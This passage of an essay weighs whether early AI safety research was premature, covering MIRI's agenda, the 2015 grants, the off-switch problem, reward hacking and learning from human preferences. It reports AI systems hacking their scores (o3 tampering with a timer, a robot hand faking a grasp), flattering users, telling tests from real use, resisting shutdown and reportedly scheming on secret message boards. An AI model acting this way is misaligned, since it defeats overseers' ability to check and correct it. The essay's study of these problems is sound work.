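If human-level AI needed new algorithms, as Ng had told Splinter, early safety researchers might have been solving the wrong problem. An engineer working on air safety in 1880 would have studied balloons and learned about gas leaks and fires. Very little of this would have helped with stalling wings, metal fatigue or collisions between jets. Engineers who waited for aeroplanes could examine real crashes and had better instruments.

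In the illustration above, if none of the work done in the first 25 years fits the eventual technology, starting early wastes the money and leaves the chance of being too late at 38%. If a third of the work carries over, the chance falls to 18%, nearly as low as if all of it did. If less than a fifth carries over, there is no gain. The exact thresholds come from invented numbers, but they show that Ng had to argue that almost none of the early work would be usable, because even a modest fraction could be worth having.

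Bensinger cited quantum-resistant encryption as a precedent for early safety work. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Cryptographers began to design replacements, and the US government published its first standards for them in 2024, before anyone had built a quantum computer large enough to carry out the attack. The cryptographers were able to prepare for a machine that did not exist, but they had an advantage that AI safety researchers lacked, because Shor had told them precisely what the machine would be able to do.

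### MIRI's mathematical agenda

MIRI tried to get around this difficulty by looking for problems that would arise however people built advanced AI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out a research programme that they expected to be useful whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. They conceded much of what Ng would say two months into 2015, writing that most of the work of making a smarter-than-human system safe was "difficult if not impossible" to begin without a working design for one. They proposed to work on the problems that could be studied without such a design.

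Soares and Fallenstein took the history of computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a branching tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what they were trying to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence.

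One of their topics was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove or disprove. Another was how a system can trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it cannot predict. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of formal logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This makes the second problem hard, because such a system also cannot prove the consistency of a successor that reasons in the same way.

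A third topic, the shutdown problem, is closely related to Russell's coffee robot. The task is to find an objective that makes a machine switch off when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. The machine will try to prevent the press if it scores more by working than by shutting down, and will try to get someone to press the button if the reverse is true. Stuart Armstrong suggested making the two scores equal, but then the machine has no reason to keep the button in working order.

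MIRI made some progress on assigning probabilities to unproved statements. In 2016 its researchers published a method that treats the probabilities as market prices and corrects them whenever a trader could profit from an inconsistency. The method is far too slow for practical use, and companies trained their language models without it.

MIRI later judged its own work harshly. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new directions that it largely kept private. Three years later its director, Nate Soares, said that these new directions, not the mathematics of 2014, had "largely failed", according to *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*. In a broader end-of-year report, MIRI (2024) wrote that safety research, both its own and the whole field's, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now tries to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. From 2019 to 2023 it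 spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, or at least $29 million in all.

Ng could take the lack of results as confirmation that the work was premature, while MIRI concluded that the problem needed more time than the world had left. The lack of results is consistent with both views, but the kind of AI that arrived supports Ng's. Much of the agenda concerned machines with explicit objectives and formal reasoning, while language models learn their behaviour from examples.

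The shutdown problem held up better, since Palisade Research's tests about ten years later showed that it was real. But in Google DeepMind's version of those tests, a clearer instruction in English solved the problem, and nobody could have tried that on the systems of 2014.

### What the 2015 grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute funded a wider range of work. It received nearly 300 applications for the money Musk had pledged, and on 1 July 2015 it announced grants totalling about $7 million to 37 teams. Kumar (2015) listed some of the projects in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on AI systems that explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich, one of the sceptics in the Edge collection, received a grant to study how a system can recognise a situation its designers did not foresee.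 Benja Fallenstein of MIRI also received a grant.

The largest award mentioned in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* is $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Others were much smaller. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting project, got $49,310. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this, together with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, was enough to fund one part-time researcher for a little over a year.

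Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gets most of its money from a co-founder of Facebook, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It considered it premature to be confident about which lines of research would matter, and said the greatest risk was that the work "may simply turn out not to contribute usefully". Ng's objection was similar, but Open Philanthropy treated this uncertainty as a reason to try many approaches.

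Deep learning, the area that turned out to matter most, was also somewhat under-represented among the programme's winners. Open Philanthropy noted this and suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew.

Three of the projects, including one Russell led at Berkeley, studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. In 2016 he and three colleagues used a similar idea in *The Off-Switch Game*, which shows how a machine's uncertainty about its objective can make it accept correction. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts, the expected value is 2 points, and if it switches itself off, the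 value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner allows only good actions, the expected value rises to 6 points, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

The result holds for any machine that reasons in this way, so researchers could work it out without waiting for a particular technology. But a robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking, and one whose owner often makes mistakes may do better by ignoring the owner. Companies do not build chatbots to calculate in this way, so the result has influenced researchers' thinking more than products.

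The 2015 grants did not need to come before deep learning to be useful, and several would probably have produced more if the researchers had waited a few years for better systems to study. Their clearest benefit was bringing people into the field. Paul Christiano led one of the funded projects, on learning human values, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the applications. Within two years, both had helped write the two papers that did most to turn early safety work into ordinary machine-learning research.

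### A list of accidents and a way to train machines

The first of these papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came out in June 2016, 16 months after Ng first compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars. Several of its six authors worked at Google Brain, which Ng had helped to start. They set aside superintelligence and asked what could go wrong with a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a harmful side effect).
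- If it earns points for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes or cover the mess up (reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job).
- It might do careless work because its owner has no time to check everything.
- While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It might learn habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory.

Researchers could reproduce small versions of all five accidents with 2016 software. The boat that circled a lagoon for points six months later was a case of reward hacking. This research directly answered Ng's claim that such work could not be productive, because it dealt with faults an engineer could measure rather than "evil".

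The faults persisted after they were named. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had hacked its score in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. For example, when it had to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with the timer. The list had therefore accurately described faults in systems that did not exist when it was written, including language models, which it hardly covered.

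It is harder to argue that the paper had to appear in 2016. Companies run into reward hacking whenever they train agents, and they have to reduce it to sell those agents. An early description probably saved the companies some time.

The second paper was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Amodei and four others at OpenAI and DeepMind. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score for each outcome. As the boat showed, people are bad at writing down the right score. The paper's answer was to let the system learn the score from people's choices, in a loop of three steps:

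1. The system tries something, and a person watches two short video clips of its attempts and chooses the better one.
2. A second network learns to give each clip a score that predicts such choices.
3. The system practises to raise its predicted score, and produces new clips for the person to compare.

The second network relies on a standard formula. If clip A has score *a* and clip B has score *b*, then:

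chance that a person prefers A = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the choices that people made. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, though nobody had written a definition of a backflip.

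In 2022 OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions. People preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that had not had this training. ChatGPT came out later that year, and learning from human preferences became a standard part of training chatbots.

The best evidence against Ng is that safety researchers developed the method on simple video games and simulated robots, and it carried over to a technology that none of them had been working with. It did not need the kind of new algorithms Ng was waiting for. The five years between the first paper and ChatGPT also suggest that the lead time was useful.

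It is less clear whether the research made the world safer. Chatbots trained this way are more likely to refuse dangerous requests and to do what people mean. But the training also made them much easier to sell, which brought more money and competitors into AI. Christiano has defended the research as a necessary step towards supervising more capable systems, and thinks it sped up AI only a little. A company that wanted a useful chatbot would probably have invented something similar before long.

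The method's inventors also noticed a weakness at once. One simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. The system had learned to produce what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of things by mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT far too flattering, partly by giving more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. The problem gets worse as models do work that people cannot easily check.

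Other safety methods support Ng's position, because nobody could have developed them in 2015. For example, AISI's researchers studied Claude Mythos 5's attacks by reading its written reasoning. They could do this only because current models work through problems in ordinary language, which few people had foreseen.

### Whether safety methods are keeping up

The lead-time rule is more urgent now than in 2015, because human-level AI appears to be closer. Its urgency also depends on whether the time needed for a solution has shrunk.

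On some measures, safety has improved quickly. In December 2025 AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one. But AISI had found a general way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The improvement also concerns misuse by people, which is a different problem from a system pursuing a misspecified objective.

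The evidence on control is worse. The second *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. In August 2026 Platformer cited revelations that OpenAI models had been scheming against the company for months on secret message boards, and concluded that people's ability to control AI systems was "no longer a theoretical question".

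Companies' plans for more advanced systems also scored poorly in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published reviewers' grades for seven leading AI companies. None got better than a D for its plans to keep human-level AI and superintelligence under control. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it is not neutral, but Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have expressed similar fears from inside the industry.

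AI might shorten the time needed by doing safety research. This gives some support to people who wanted to wait, since a month of work with such help might achieve more than a year of work in 2015. Soares and Fallenstein had foreseen this possibility and its main difficulty, which is that nobody can safely give the problem of deceptive machines to a machine that has a reason to deceive. AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research were only partly reassuring.

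METR's time horizons show roughly how fast capability is growing, but no comparable measure exists for safety, so no one can calculate how far behind safety is. The lack of a measure is also a reason not to assume, as Ng did in the 2017 version of his remark, that there will be plenty of time.

### What early safety work took from nearer harms

Even successful research on superintelligence has a real downside if it takes money, talent or attention from problems that are hurting people now. In 2015 it took very little money. The US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, were spending as much every two hours as the Future of Life Institute awarded to all 37 teams. Google had reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind the year before, more than 60 times Musk's whole pledge. About 3,800 people went to the main machine-learning conference that December, so a few dozen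 small projects can hardly have deprived the field of talent.

Some of the grants also went to problems that the builders considered more urgent. Kumar listed a study by Michael Webb of Stanford on keeping AI's economic effects beneficial, which was Ng's concern. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study how people could keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, shared Ng's complaint about films and said that the *Terminator* story "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

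The field is much larger now. Stephen McAleese, who tracks its growth, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, roughly 600 of them on technical research. Estimates put charitable spending on the field in 2024 at a little over $100 million. Many of these people could have been improving medical software or studying unemployment, so the loss to other work is no longer trivial. But the field is still small compared with the AI industry. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta spent about $400 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and equipment for AI. A government looking for money to retrain truck drivers would find far more in that spending than in safety research.

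Open Philanthropy identified a risk that attention to the danger might lead to counterproductive regulation. It expected research to reduce this risk on balance, since legislators who understand a problem should write better rules. Ng later complained that such regulation was coming, but he blamed large companies rather than researchers.

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested Ng's complaint that talk of evil AI helped to hide the loss of jobs. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), they described experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read different headlines about AI. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but remained just as worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In every group, people were more concerned about the immediate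 harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments measured the reactions of ordinary readers, whereas Ng wanted a serious conversation among government and business leaders, whose time is more limited. European Union legislators nevertheless dealt with both subjects in the AI Act of 2024, which has rules for software that screens job applicants and separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.
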